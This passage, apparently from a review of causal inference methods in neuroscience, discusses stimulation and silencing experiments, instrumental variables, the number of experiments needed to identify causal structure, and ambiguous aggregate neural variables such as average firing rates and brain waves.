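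| Drugs such as muscimol | The drug silences cell bodies around the injection | Near-complete silence, often for a whole session | The drug spreads to neighbouring tissue |
| Lesions | The researcher destroys the tissue | Complete and permanent | The damage may include fibres that connect other areas |
| Transcranial magnetic stimulation | A coil held against the head induces currents in the brain | Shifts activity by an amount that is hard to measure | The currents spread, and the person hears and feels the pulses |

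Silencing comes closest to taking full control of X, but it only sets X to zero. A decoder might use the difference between 20 and 25 spikes per second, and comparing normal firing with silence may reveal little about that difference. Stimulation usually adds to the ordinary causes of X without removing them.

Researchers can switch currents and light on and off at random from trial to trial. Drug effects last much longer, so researchers have to compare whole sessions or blocks of trials, and they often inject saline on other days to check for effects of the injection itself.

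### When a manipulation reaches other variables

Suppose stimulation (I) excites both the neural variable X and a neighbouring population W:

I → X → R and I → W → R.

If stimulation raises X and W by one unit each, and R = bX + wW + noise, then it raises R by b + w. An increase of one unit in R could mean that b is 1 and w is 0, or the reverse. More trials give a more precise estimate of the sum, but they do not show how much X and W each contribute. Randomising the stimulation does not help either, because it still affects R through both X and W.

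Recording W and adjusting for it works only if W and R have no hidden common cause. Suppose X has no effect on R, and alertness (H) affects both W and R:

X = I; W = I + H + noise; R = W + 2H + noise,

where H and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. A regression of R on X and W gives X a coefficient of −1 instead of 0, because W is a collider on the path I → W ← H → R.

A second manipulation is a better remedy. If stimulating a nearby site raises W by one unit without changing X, its effect is w, and subtracting w from the first result leaves b. Many control experiments follow this logic. They depend on knowing which cells each manipulation reaches, and Watkins de Jong (2023) points out that optogenetic studies often don't record beyond the illuminated site, although cells outside the target also respond.

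### Stimulating motion-sensitive cortex

C. Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome reported the classic stimulation experiment in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (1990). In area MT, neurons that prefer the same direction of motion lie close together. While a monkey judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, the researchers passed a weak current through an electrode in one such cluster on a random half of the trials. The current made the monkey more likely to choose the cluster's preferred direction. Since the monkey earned rewards for judging the dots correctly, it had no incentive to follow the current.

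The current probably reached other cells too, so the experiment did not meet Woodward's conditions for any single neuron. But a general disturbance would not push choices towards upward motion at one site and downward motion at another. Any other population responsible for the effect would need to share the cluster's preferred direction, as cells connected to it might. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that direction signals in MT or closely linked cells affect the choice. It does not show that the spontaneous fluctuations behind choice probability affect the choice on an ordinary trial, because they may be much smaller than the change the current produced.

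### Silencing two areas that predict the choice

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP. Monkeys watched a moving pattern for about a second, then answered by looking at one of two targets. LIP firing ramps up or down as a monkey views the motion, at a rate that depends on the strength of the evidence. This made LIP a natural candidate for where the brain adds up evidence.

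The researchers silenced each area with muscimol and used electrodes a millimetre from the injection to check that the cells had stopped firing.

| Area | Mean choice probability | Silencing sessions | Fall in sensitivity to motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | 68.5 per cent |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | 3.7 per cent (p = 0.16) |

The monkeys apparently did not need the area that better predicted their choices. This may be a real example of the pattern in Models A and B, where the neuron with no effect also had the higher choice probability.

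Two controls strengthen the comparison. In three of the MT sessions, moving the pattern to a part of the visual field outside the silenced region restored performance, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys drowsy. The LIP injections did affect behaviour in another task. When the monkeys could freely look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the injection less often.

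The LIP result is also reasonably precise. The reported test implies a 95 per cent interval from roughly a 9 per cent fall in sensitivity to a 2 per cent rise, which excludes an effect close to the size of the one in MT. Katz and colleagues suggest that the choice signal in LIP may come from feedback or develop through long training. They also allow that LIP may contribute to decisions alongside other areas that can support them without it.

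### When silencing and lesions disagree

A large effect of silencing can be misleading too. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied two skills that animals retain after researchers permanently destroy a particular brain area. Temporarily silencing the same area badly impaired both skills.

In the first case, rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting muscimol into the motor cortex of five rats sharply reduced their success and disrupted their paw movements. Exciting the same area with light also impaired performance. Yet rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed performed normally when first tested, 5 to 10 days after the lesion. In one rat that received both muscimol and a lesion, the lowest dose of muscimol disrupted movement, but the later lesion had no visible effect when tested after ten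 days.

The second case was zebra finch song. A brain region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another region, HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing. After the researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days later and sang much as before. In five other birds, the researchers silenced Nif with the drug muscimol, and the songs became variable and unstructured, like those of birds without HVC. To test whether the drug had affected the song by leaking into HVC, the researchers also injected it just above Nif, closer to HVC, and the song did not change.

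Recordings from HVC help explain the difference. In four birds with successful one-sided Nif lesions, HVC activity dropped immediately and its pattern during singing changed. Spontaneous activity recovered over several hours, and the song was back to normal by the second day. By the third day, the activity pattern during singing differed from the original by no more than ordinary recording drift. Otchy and colleagues reproduced a similar recovery in a simulated HVC by letting its neurons adjust their own excitability after losing their input. They cannot exclude other mechanisms, but relearning is unlikely because the song returned without practice.

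Nif satisfies the definition of a cause here, because silencing it changes the song. The path from Nif through HVC to the song is consistent with Woodward's third condition, because it runs through the silenced region. But this result does not show that Nif supplies the pattern of the song. Otchy and colleagues distinguish an instructive area, which contributes information or computation that the behaviour needs, from a permissive one, whose activity only has to be present for other circuits to work. Researchers often can't tell the two apart by silencing alone.

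*Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (2025) reports that strong silencing of a mouse's cortex can cause a rebound of activity that triggers actions. An experimenter who ignored the rebound could easily mistake an effect of switching off the silencing light for an effect of the silencing itself. To limit the rebound, the researchers silenced the premotor cortex for only 0.6 seconds, including a gradual release over the last 0.3 seconds. The rebound still grew over sessions, so they analysed only the first two days. With these precautions, silencing shifted when mice licked by an average of 0.47 seconds.

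### What a null result shows

Suppose two areas, X₁ and X₂, carry the same signal, and an animal presses a lever if either is active. Silencing either one alone doesn't affect the response, but silencing both abolishes it. Each area is still a direct cause, because it determines the response when the other is silent. A null result from silencing one area therefore shows that the behaviour can occur without that area under the conditions of the test, not that the area normally has no influence.

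Something similar happens in mouse premotor cortex. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons on both sides of the brain show activity that predicts the movement. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to briefly silence large parts of one side. As Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, this disrupted the preparatory activity, but the pattern quickly recovered when the silencing ended. When both sides were silenced, it did not recover by the end of the waiting period. Apparently, either side can maintain the plan, and the connection between them lets one restore the other. An experimenter who silenced only one side and looked only at the final movement could have missed that side's contribution.

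Compensation creates a different problem, because it makes the size of the effect depend on when the experimenter measures it. Suppose that both areas normally contribute, with R = 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, and carry the same signal. Just after the experimenter silences X₁, the response to that signal halves. If later stages then come to rely on X₂ alone, so that R = X₂, the response returns to full strength. Silencing X₁ has then changed the equation for R as well as the value of X₁.

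Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, found evidence that monkeys can compensate for silencing of the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). They silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys, using muscimol in three and a drug-activated receptor in the fourth. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before silencing. In most sessions this bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone by trial 500, although the neurons remained silent. In the three monkeys given muscimol, the bias also weakened from one session to the next.

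Compensation might explain why Katz and colleagues found no effect, but they looked for changes within and across sessions and saw no sign of it. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that they silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue than Katz and colleagues did, and suspect that the earlier injections spared many relevant neurons, which could then have taken over faster. The two tasks also differed in ways that may have affected how useful LIP was.

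The newer result makes it hard to maintain that LIP has no influence on these choices. It supports less strongly the idea that LIP adds up evidence about motion, since silencing mainly biased the monkeys towards one side and had inconsistent effects on their sensitivity. Jeurissen and colleagues argue that silencing LIP in one hemisphere should produce a bias when the other hemisphere's LIP still works.

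### Magnetic stimulation and difference in differences

In healthy people, researchers mostly have to stimulate from outside the skull. Barretto-Garcia, Grueschow and colleagues (*Causal evidence for a domain-specific role of left superior frontal sulcus*, 2026) tested a part of the frontal cortex whose activity varies with the evidence for perceptual decisions. Twenty hungry people in a scanner looked at pairs of food items, choosing the larger item in some blocks and the one they would rather eat in others. The pictures and button presses were the same in both tasks. After four runs, each person received a 50-second burst of magnetic pulses intended to reduce activity in the area, then completed four more runs.

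A simple comparison of before and after would confuse stimulation with practice, boredom and fatigue. The researchers therefore used a method called difference in differences, with the preference task as the control:

effect = (after − before, size task) − (after − before, preference task).

For example, if accuracy fell by 6 points in the size task and by 1 point in the preference task, the estimate would be a fall of 5 points. This estimate is valid only if accuracy would have changed by the same amount in both tasks without stimulation.

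Accuracy fell in the size task (p = 0.008) but did not detectably change in the preference task (p = 0.69). A claim about size judgements specifically depends on the difference between these two changes, and the evidence for that difference is not especially strong (p = 0.034). People also became faster in both tasks, which could be due to practice.

In a model of the decision process, the lower accuracy came from people settling for less evidence before answering. The scans supported this, because the signal that tracked accumulated evidence in the stimulated area fell during size judgements but not preference judgements. Fatigue that affected only size judgements could still produce some of these results, although size accuracy was already recovering in the second run after stimulation. Barretto-Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out small effects on preference choices.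 Stimulation might also have sped up a perceptual stage that both tasks share.

### Instruments and the Wald ratio

Much of the random variation in an experiment nudges X without controlling it. Economists have long used such variation under the name of instrumental variables. For S to be an instrument for the effect of X on R, it must meet three conditions:

- **Relevance:** S affects X.
- **Exclusion:** S affects R only through X.
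- **Independence:** S and R have no common cause.

These are essentially Woodward's conditions without the requirement of full control. If S has two values, 0 and 1, the effect of X is the Wald ratio:

(E[R | S = 1] − E[R | S = 0]) / (E[X | S = 1] − E[X | S = 0]).

The numerator is the effect of S on the response, and the denominator is its effect on the neural variable. *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why the division matters. If a light pulse raises a neuron's probability of firing from 0.2 to 0.3, it adds a spike on only one trial in ten. Assuming that every pulse adds a spike would make the neuron's effect look ten times too small.

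When S takes many values, the ratio becomes the covariance of S and R divided by the covariance of S and X. Using a randomised picture contrast (S) as the instrument in the earlier models gives these results:

| Model | Covariance of S and X | Covariance of S and R | Wald ratio | True effect of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The family member with b = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
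| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ratio recovers the effect in the second row, a case that independence tests could not settle. In Model C the ratio is wrong because the route that bypasses the neuron breaks the exclusion condition. This violation cannot be detected from data on S, X and R.

In general, if S changes X by a units and also changes R directly by c units, the ratio equals b + c/a. When the instrument is weak, a is small, so even a small direct effect can produce a large error. With a = 0.1 and c = 0.05, the error is 0.5. A weak instrument also makes the estimate less precise. In Model A, 300 trials give the ratio a standard error of about 0.18, roughly twice that of an ordinary regression slope. If the effect of contrast on X were a tenth as large, the standard error would be about 1.8, and matching the original precision would take 100 times as many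 trials.

A picture is a poor instrument for testing a single neuron's effect on the response, because it can also affect the response through many other neurons. A better instrument has to act more directly on the neuron.

### When only bounds follow

Estimating the average effect as a single number requires a further assumption beyond the three conditions, such as linear relations or an effect that is the same on every trial. Suppose an animal goes left or right on each trial, and a laser, switched on at random, raises the firing of some neurons. The table gives the outcomes per 100 trials.

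| Firing and choice | Laser off | Laser on |
|---|---|---|
| High firing, left | 18 | 48 |
| High firing, right | 2 | 12 |
| Low firing, left | 26 | 12 |
| Low firing, right | 54 | 28 |

The laser raises the number of high-firing trials from 20 to 60 and the number of left choices from 44 to 60. The Wald ratio is the increase in left choices divided by the increase in high-firing trials, which is 16/40, or 0.4. If the laser never lowers firing, it determines whether firing is high on 40 trials in every 100, and on those trials high firing raises the chance of going left by 40 percentage points.

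On the other 60 trials, the laser made no difference to whether firing was high or low, so the experiment can't show what would have happened at the opposite level. Depending on those unseen outcomes, the average effect over all trials could be anywhere from 2 to 62 points. Alexander Balke and Pearl worked out the tightest possible bounds for problems of this kind in the 1990s. Here the bounds show that the average effect is positive, and a stronger laser would narrow them.

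Bounds can also allow for a small failure of exclusion. The linear effect of X on R lies between 0.7 and 1.3 if the ratio is 1, S changes X by one unit, and the direct effect of S on R is at most 0.3 in either direction. The investigator still has to justify the 0.3 limit.

### A neuron's refractory period as an instrument

Light that stimulates many neurons at once is not a valid instrument for any one of them, since it can affect the outcome through the others. Lepperød and colleagues look for randomness within the neuron. After firing, a neuron cannot fire again for a few milliseconds, however strong the stimulation. If a light pulse arrives during this refractory period, the neuron does not respond but its neighbours do. Comparing those trials with the rest might therefore isolate that neuron's contribution.

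They tested the idea on simulated neurons because they knew of no clean recordings with a known answer. In the smallest simulation, light excited neurons A and B, but only B drove a third neuron, C. The instrument was whether the candidate neuron had fired just before the light pulse. X was whether it fired in response, and the outcome was whether C fired shortly afterwards. Ordinary regression and the usual analysis of correlated spikes falsely indicated that A drove C. The Wald ratio was close to the true effect for both neurons, with a slight negative bias for A.

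The bias arose because the timing of a neuron's last spike isn't perfectly random. The state of the network affects both when the neuron fires and how active C is. The researchers corrected for this by using difference in differences again, subtracting the same comparison made one time window earlier. The combined method correctly estimated an effect for B and almost none for A. Exclusion may also fail, because the spike that makes a neuron refractory can itself influence C.

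The combined method also had lower errors than the alternatives across 480 larger simulated networks with varying sizes, connection strengths and stimulation strengths. But its accuracy declined when strong shared input drove the network or when the light reached a larger share of the neurons. It also needed about a million pulses to converge, which would take about 14 hours of continuous recording at the simulated rate of roughly one pulse every 50 milliseconds. Lepperød and colleagues therefore recommend it for small or sparsely connected systems, or when the light reaches only a few neurons, but not for densely stimulated mammalian cortex.

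The outcome in this work is another neuron's firing. Using an animal's choice instead would be harder, because one extra spike probably changes a choice very little and each trial gives only one choice.

### Estimating every effect in a fly's brain

Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose using instrumental variables on an entire nervous system. A connectome, which is a map of the synapses between neurons, shows which neurons can affect each other directly but not how strongly they do so in a living animal. The researchers call the full set of those strengths the effectome. They would stimulate selected neurons with randomly flickering lasers and record how others respond. The experimenter controls the laser, so brain activity cannot affect it, and it acts only through cells that carry the light-sensitive protein.

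In a simulation of two unconnected neurons with a shared hidden input, ordinary regression found a connection no matter how much data it used. The estimate that used the laser as an instrument converged on zero. The researchers then simulated all 121,327 connected neurons in the fly's brain map, stimulating one and recording the rest. The estimates were right on average but very noisy. Only about 0.01 per cent of pairs of neurons share a synapse, so nearly all the true effects were zero, and the small random errors in estimating them together outweighed the few real effects. Even with the longest simulated recording, the estimates explained none of the variation in the strength of the true effects.

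Using the connectome as a starting assumption reduced the error at least tenfold. The improved method pulls the estimate for any pair of neurons without a known synapse strongly towards zero, and estimates for other pairs more gently towards a value based on the number of synapses. Enough data can still correct a wrong starting assumption. With the longest recording, the method explained more than 90 per cent of the variation.

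The test favoured the method somewhat, because the researchers simulated the effects by adding errors to the same connectome. In a real fly, synapse counts may be a worse guide to connection strength, and effects can change with the state of the brain. The method's linear estimates would then describe the effect of a small nudge in a particular state. Pospisil and colleagues suggest starting with the circuits predicted from the connectome to have the largest influence on the brain's activity. The ten most influential patterns involve about 50 neurons each on average, few enough to make experiments plausible.

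### Combining causal search with amygdala stimulation

No comparable wiring map exists for the human brain. In *Causal mapping of emotion networks in the human brain*, Dubois, Oya and colleagues (2017) propose running causal search on ordinary brain scans, then checking parts of the result by stimulation. They targeted the amygdala, which helps coordinate responses to threat.

They divided the brain into 110 regions and searched scans of people at rest. One data set came from 880 people and another from a single person scanned repeatedly over a year. To make the samples from the 880 people nearly independent, they kept only one image every 25 seconds. They used a fast version of greedy equivalence search and split the 880 people into 11 groups of 80 to see which connections recurred. At the setting they chose, the search connected about 10 per cent of all possible pairs of regions, and about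 80 per cent of those connections were reproducible across the groups.

The directions of the arrows were much less reliable. In simulations with a similar density of connections, the search failed to assign directions to many connections when it should have been able to. On small samples of the real data, a second algorithm found largely the same connections but often gave them different directions. Dubois and colleagues therefore reported only which regions were connected.

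Stimulation could show the direction of some connections that the search leaves undirected. Some neurosurgical patients already have electrodes in the amygdala for medical reasons, and the researchers could pass a current through these while scanning the whole brain. If the search connects the amygdala to another region and stimulating the amygdala changes activity there, that is evidence for an arrow leading out of the amygdala. However, the current does not fully control the amygdala's activity, and it may spread to other tissue. A response also does not show that the effect is direct, since it could pass through a third region.

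Causal search and stimulation complement each other. The search covers the whole brain but assumes that the regions have no hidden common causes and no feedback loops. Stimulation can reveal an effect without either assumption, but each electrode tests only the effects of activity at one site. Reproducing the search's results in other groups of people does not rule out hidden causes, because an unrecorded structure can drive the same two regions in every group. The researchers left out the brainstem, for instance, because their map treated it as a single region. They also left emotional behaviour itself for later work.

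### How many experiments fix a diagram

Frederick Eberhardt, who ran the causal searches for Dubois and colleagues, has also studied how many experiments it takes to determine a whole diagram. In 2005 he, Glymour and Scheines considered experiments that can randomise any number of variables at once. With d variables and no hidden common causes, log₂(d) + 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case necessary, so eight brain areas need at most four. Suppose each area has a different three-digit binary label. The first experiment randomises the areas whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits. Any two areas differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and leaves the other free, which reveals the direction of any arrow between them. A fourth data set can show which areas are connected.

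With hidden common causes, the number of experiments required rises to d, one for each variable. Suppose an experimenter sets X₁ and wants to know whether it affects R directly or only through X₂. Conditioning on X₂ is unsafe because X₂ may be a collider between X₁ and a hidden cause of R, so the experimenter has to set X₂ as well. The safe way to find all the direct causes of one variable is to randomise every other variable. Doing this for each of eight areas takes eight experiments, each of which controls seven areas at once.

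Manipulating one area at a time may never be enough to identify the correct causal diagram. In *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (2013), Eberhardt describes two different diagrams that no observation or single-variable experiment can tell apart. In a simple case of this kind, a response circuit receives its own copies of the hidden inputs to X₁ and X₂, and X₁ affects the circuit directly only when both areas differ from the values their usual inputs would produce. Setting either area alone never creates that condition, so only an experiment that sets both can reveal the direct effect.

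Stronger assumptions make the task easier. Antti Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Patrik Hoyer showed in 2013 that, if all relations are linear, it is enough that, for any two variables, one experiment sets the first and leaves the second free, and another does the opposite. Five experiments achieve this for eight areas if each area is set in a different pair of experiments. Even then, each experiment has to control several areas at once, independently of one another and without affecting the rest except through the areas it controls. Current tools can seldom do this.

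## Choosing the neural variable: spikes, waves and averages

Every method described so far assumes that the researcher has already chosen a neural variable X. Most such variables are summaries. An average firing rate leaves out which neurons fired, and the power of a rhythm leaves out which cells produced it, so many patterns of activity give the same value of X. If those patterns affect behaviour differently, setting X to a given value has no single effect, even with perfect tools and unlimited trials.

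### Manipulations with no single effect

The standard example comes from Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. In their made-up numbers, each type is either low or high:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
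| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium gives a probability of heart disease of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which type of cholesterol is high. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. Observational data do not remove the ambiguity. In their example, 61 per cent of people with medium cholesterol have heart disease, but this figure is an average that depends on how many people in that population have each type high. A randomised trial of one diet would correctly measure that diet's effect, but the results would not show that another diet could produce the same total and have the opposite effect. Weichwald and Peters think this ambiguity partly explains a historical dispute over whether high-cholesterol diets harm the heart.

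They suggest a neural counterpart, in which some activity delays a response and other activity speeds it up by increasing attention. Let A be the average rate of a group of neurons that speeds up the response, and B the average rate of an equally large group that slows it down. Each is a deviation from its usual level. The experimenter uses the average over both groups:

R = A − B + noise; X = (A + B)/2.

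There are many ways to raise X from 0 to 1, including these:

| Manipulation | A | B | Change in the mean of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excite only the first group | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Excite both groups equally | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Excite only the second group | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Off-target effects cannot explain this, because none of these manipulations reaches any neuron outside the two groups. In recordings, the relation between X and R also changes with the variances of A and B. If A and B are independent, with variances 4 and 1, a regression of R on X has a slope of 1.2. In a task that swaps the two variances, the slope is −1.2. Two laboratories could therefore each describe their own data correctly and still report opposite relations between the same average and the same behaviour.

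Whether setting a variable has an ambiguous effect depends on the outcome as well as on the variable. In Spirtes and Scheines's second set of numbers, the probability of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for low, medium or high total cholesterol, regardless of how much of it is HDL. Setting total cholesterol then has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on another disease that depends only on HDL is still ambiguous. Likewise, if R were A + B + noise, setting X would have a definite effect on R but an ambiguous effect on a muscle that only the first group drives.

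An ambiguous variable can also mislead a causal search. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) shows this with the cholesterol example. Suppose A drives one muscle, R₁, and B drives another, R₂, and the experimenter records X but not A or B. If A and B are independent, so are R₁ and R₂. Each correlates with X, and the two become dependent given X, with a partial correlation of −0.33 if A, B and each muscle's noise have variance 1. The PC algorithm would therefore draw R₁ → X ← R₂, which wrongly implies that the movements caused the brain activity that preceded them.

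Independence tests alone can't distinguish this from a real collider. Casini and colleagues propose examining the independent sources of variation behind the recordings, which one can estimate if they are not normally distributed. A real collider usually has some noise of its own, whereas all the variation in the average comes from A and B and also reaches one of the muscles. In practice, measurement error would give a recorded average its own noise too, which could hide the problem.

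### When a coarse model agrees with a fine one

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, define when a model of summaries is a valid replacement for a more detailed one. Take a fine model of single neurons, a coarse model of averages, and the rule for calculating the averages. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if there is a way to match each fine intervention to a coarse one so that:

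- setting the neurons and then calculating the averages gives the same distribution as making the matching intervention in the coarse model;
- every coarse intervention has at least one fine intervention that matches it;
- if one fine intervention extends another by setting more variables, the same is true of the coarse interventions that match them.

The last condition fails, for example, when X₁ always equals 1, X₂ varies, and the coarse variable is their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 fixes the sum at 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well fixes it at 0. The second step adds to the first in the fine model but contradicts it in the coarse model, because the sum would have to be set to both 1 and 0.

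Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averaging works in a linear model of two layers if every neuron in the first layer has the same total effect on the second. A small example is

Z₁ = 0.8W₁ + 0.1W₂ + noise; Z₂ = 0.2W₁ + 0.9W₂ + noise.

Raising W₁ by 2 raises the average of the W neurons by 1. Z₁ then rises by 1.6 and Z₂ by 0.4, so their average rises by 1. If the experimenter raises W₂ by 2 instead, Z₁ rises by 0.2 and Z₂ by 1.8, so their average also rises by 1. The coarse model "average Z = average W + noise" is therefore correct however the experimenter changes the first layer.

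But suppose only Z₁ drives the behaviour, so R = Z₁. The same increase in the average of the W neurons now raises R by 1.6 or 0.2, and the coarse model fails. When the outcome is a single response, every neuron in the average must have exactly the same effect on it. Real neurons are unlikely to meet this condition. A less strict condition would allow small differences, but Rubenstein and colleagues leave it to future work.

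Each model also specifies which interventions are allowed. The theorem considers only interventions that set all the neurons in a layer. Setting one neuron leaves the average free to vary, so it does not correspond to any setting of the average. Exciting a single cell therefore does not directly test a claim about the population's mean rate. Restricting the interventions can also remove ambiguity about the average's effect. If R = 2A − B + noise and the only available tool sets A and B to the same value, raising the average by one unit raises R by 1. This result depends on the tool and need not hold for the brain's own fluctuations, in which A and B can vary separately.

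### Building the variable from its effects

Another approach is to define the variable by its effects. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) developed this approach in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* for images that affect behaviour, and noted that it also applies to neural recordings. Two patterns of activity belong to the same causal class if setting either one gives the same distribution of R. The neural variable is the class that the current pattern belongs to. Setting this variable is unambiguous because all the patterns in a class have the same effect on R.

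Without experiments, researchers can find only observational classes, which group patterns of neural activity that predict the same behaviour. For example, suppose two neurons are each on or off. Turning on the first makes the animal more likely to press a button. Turning on the second has no effect, but alertness, which nobody records, makes both the second neuron's activity and a press more likely.

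| First neuron | Second neuron | Probability of a press when the pattern occurs | Probability when the experimenter sets the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| off | on | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| on | off | 0.64 | 0.7 |
| on | on | 0.76 | 0.7 |

There are four observational classes but only two causal ones, which correspond to the first neuron being off or on. Chalupka and colleagues prove that causal classes can almost always be formed by merging observational ones. An experimenter can therefore set one pattern from each observational class and merge the classes that have the same effect. This saves no interventions with four patterns, but 100 such neurons have about 10³⁰ patterns, and if these fell into six observational classes, six interventions would be enough.

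The exceptions to the theorem have probability zero, in the same sense as exact violations of faithfulness. Near-exceptions can still cause problems when data are limited, just as near-violations of faithfulness do. The method also requires researchers to set a whole pattern of neural activity at once, which is much harder than showing someone an image.

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) extended the method to find the cause and the effect together. In its simulation, 100 neurons responded to images. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons fire together in a pulse, and a vertical bar made the same half fire in a 30 Hz rhythm, each with probability 0.8. The other neurons produced a conspicuous rhythm half the time, regardless of the image.

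The algorithm first used 10,000 images and the responses to them to estimate how likely each response was for each image. It then clustered images with similar effects and responses with similar causes. It recovered the four types of image and the four types of response, and ignored the irrelevant rhythm, which ordinary clustering would have treated as a major difference. The neural activity was the effect in this simulation, so the test provides little evidence about whether the algorithm can find the activity that drives behaviour. The researchers had also designed the images to contain the relevant features in equal proportions.

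Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that a system may have no useful coarse variable, because each causal class could contain little more than one pattern. Two patterns in a real brain probably never have exactly the same effect, so an analyst would have to decide how similar their effects must be to put them in the same class.

### Cognitive states in a worm

Grosse-Wentrup, Kumar and colleagues apply these ideas to recordings in *Neuro-cognitive multilevel causal modeling* (NC-MCM). They define a cognitive state as a group of neural states. In their view, neural activity constitutes a cognitive state rather than causing it, much as the motion of molecules constitutes the temperature of a gas. One variable can cause another only if someone could conceivably set the second without setting the first, and nobody can change a gas's temperature without changing the motion of its molecules.

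The grouping must meet two conditions. Behavioural consistency means that each behaviour has the same probability whichever neural state in a group is set. Dynamic consistency means that the probability of moving to each group at the next moment is also the same whichever state in the group is set. In a toy example, four neural states form two groups, "foraging" and "recuperating". One can then say that an animal is moving around because it is foraging, and translate this into a statement about its neurons.

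To find such groups, the researchers first train a decoder to estimate the probability of each behaviour from the neural activity, then cluster moments with similar probabilities. They then test whether the previous cognitive state helps predict the next one once the current state is known. If it does, the grouping has left out information relevant to the dynamics.

They tried this on the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. They used 18-minute recordings from five immobilised worms, each covering 107 to 131 neurons. The decoders distinguished eight behaviours with an average accuracy of 92.2 per cent. This figure may be too high, because the researchers divided the data at random, which puts neighbouring, similar moments into both the training and the test sets. With three to 19 cognitive states, they found no evidence that earlier states mattered. But they ran the clustering 100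 times for each worm and number of states and kept the run with the highest p-value, which makes the test easier to pass.

The models separated two behavioural patterns in every worm. In one, called a pirouette, the worm repeatedly reverses and turns towards its ventral side. In the other, it turns towards its dorsal side and begins a long forward run. Both include slowing down, but the slowing belonged to a different cognitive state in each. The models also make predictions that stimulation could test, for example that exciting the AVB neurons and quieting the AVE neurons during a reversal would make a turn more likely.

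The evidence for behavioural consistency is so far only observational, as Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues acknowledge, because the data included no stimulation of individual neurons. The worms were also immobilised, so the behaviour labels came from neurons whose activity normally accompanies each movement. The decoders did not use those neurons, but the "behaviour" they predicted was still a neural variable.

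The test can also miss hidden causes. It has some chance of detecting one that changes slowly, such as hunger, because such a cause would often make earlier states informative. But earlier states would not reveal a hidden cause that took a new, independent value at each moment and affected both the recorded neurons and the behaviour.

### Whether brain waves are causes or by-products

An electrode inside the brain picks up spikes from nearby neurons and slower voltage fluctuations, or waves, that reflect the combined activity of many cells. Both can predict behaviour, but neuroscientists disagree about whether the waves have any effect. *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality* (Jalaldoust and Zabeh, 2025) gives two arguments that they don't: the electrodes pool too many cells for the signal to influence any one neuron precisely, and the most persistent rhythms occur during sleep and unconsciousness.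 In favour of an effect, the waves also reflect activity below the threshold for a spike, and electrical connections between cells could let the voltage of a population affect individual neurons. Doctors also use waves to monitor anaesthesia, though this shows only that waves indicate a patient's state, not that they cause it.

Jalaldoust and Zabeh set out the possibilities as causal diagrams. In the simplest, a hidden variable H affects both the wave W and behaviour R, W ← H → R. In another, the recorded spikes C are the only common cause, W ← C → R, so adding the wave would not improve a prediction of behaviour from those spikes. They reject that diagram because waves do improve such predictions, and they add a hidden common cause alongside the spikes. The wave may also affect behaviour through other spikes, M, while the spikes C affect both the wave and behaviour, which gives C → W → M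 → R together with C → R.

They call the waves W epiphenomenal to R, given the recorded variables V, if setting the waves leaves the relation between V and R unchanged:

P(R | V, do(W)) = P(R | V).

Their graphical criterion is Rule 3 of the do-calculus. Under this rule, the waves are epiphenomenal if V d-separates them from R once we remove the arrows into every wave that affects nothing in V.

The definition does not match the ordinary meaning of a cause, which is a variable whose setting changes R. Suppose

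W = C + noise; M = W + noise; R = M + C + noise,

where C and all the noise terms are independent with variance 1. Setting the wave one unit higher raises R by one. But once C and M are known, the wave makes no further difference, so an experimenter who records both must call it epiphenomenal. If the experimenter stops recording C, the verdict changes. The slope of R on M is 1.33 in ordinary recordings but 1 when someone sets the wave, so the equation fails and the wave is no longer epiphenomenal, although nothing in the brain has changed.

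The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a hidden H affects both the wave and behaviour, and the wave affects a recorded neuron M that has no influence on behaviour:

W = H + noise; M = W + noise; R = H + noise.

Setting the wave never changes R. But M ordinarily predicts R with a slope of 0.33, because both carry information about H. Setting the wave reduces that slope to zero, so the equation fails again and the wave does not count as epiphenomenal.

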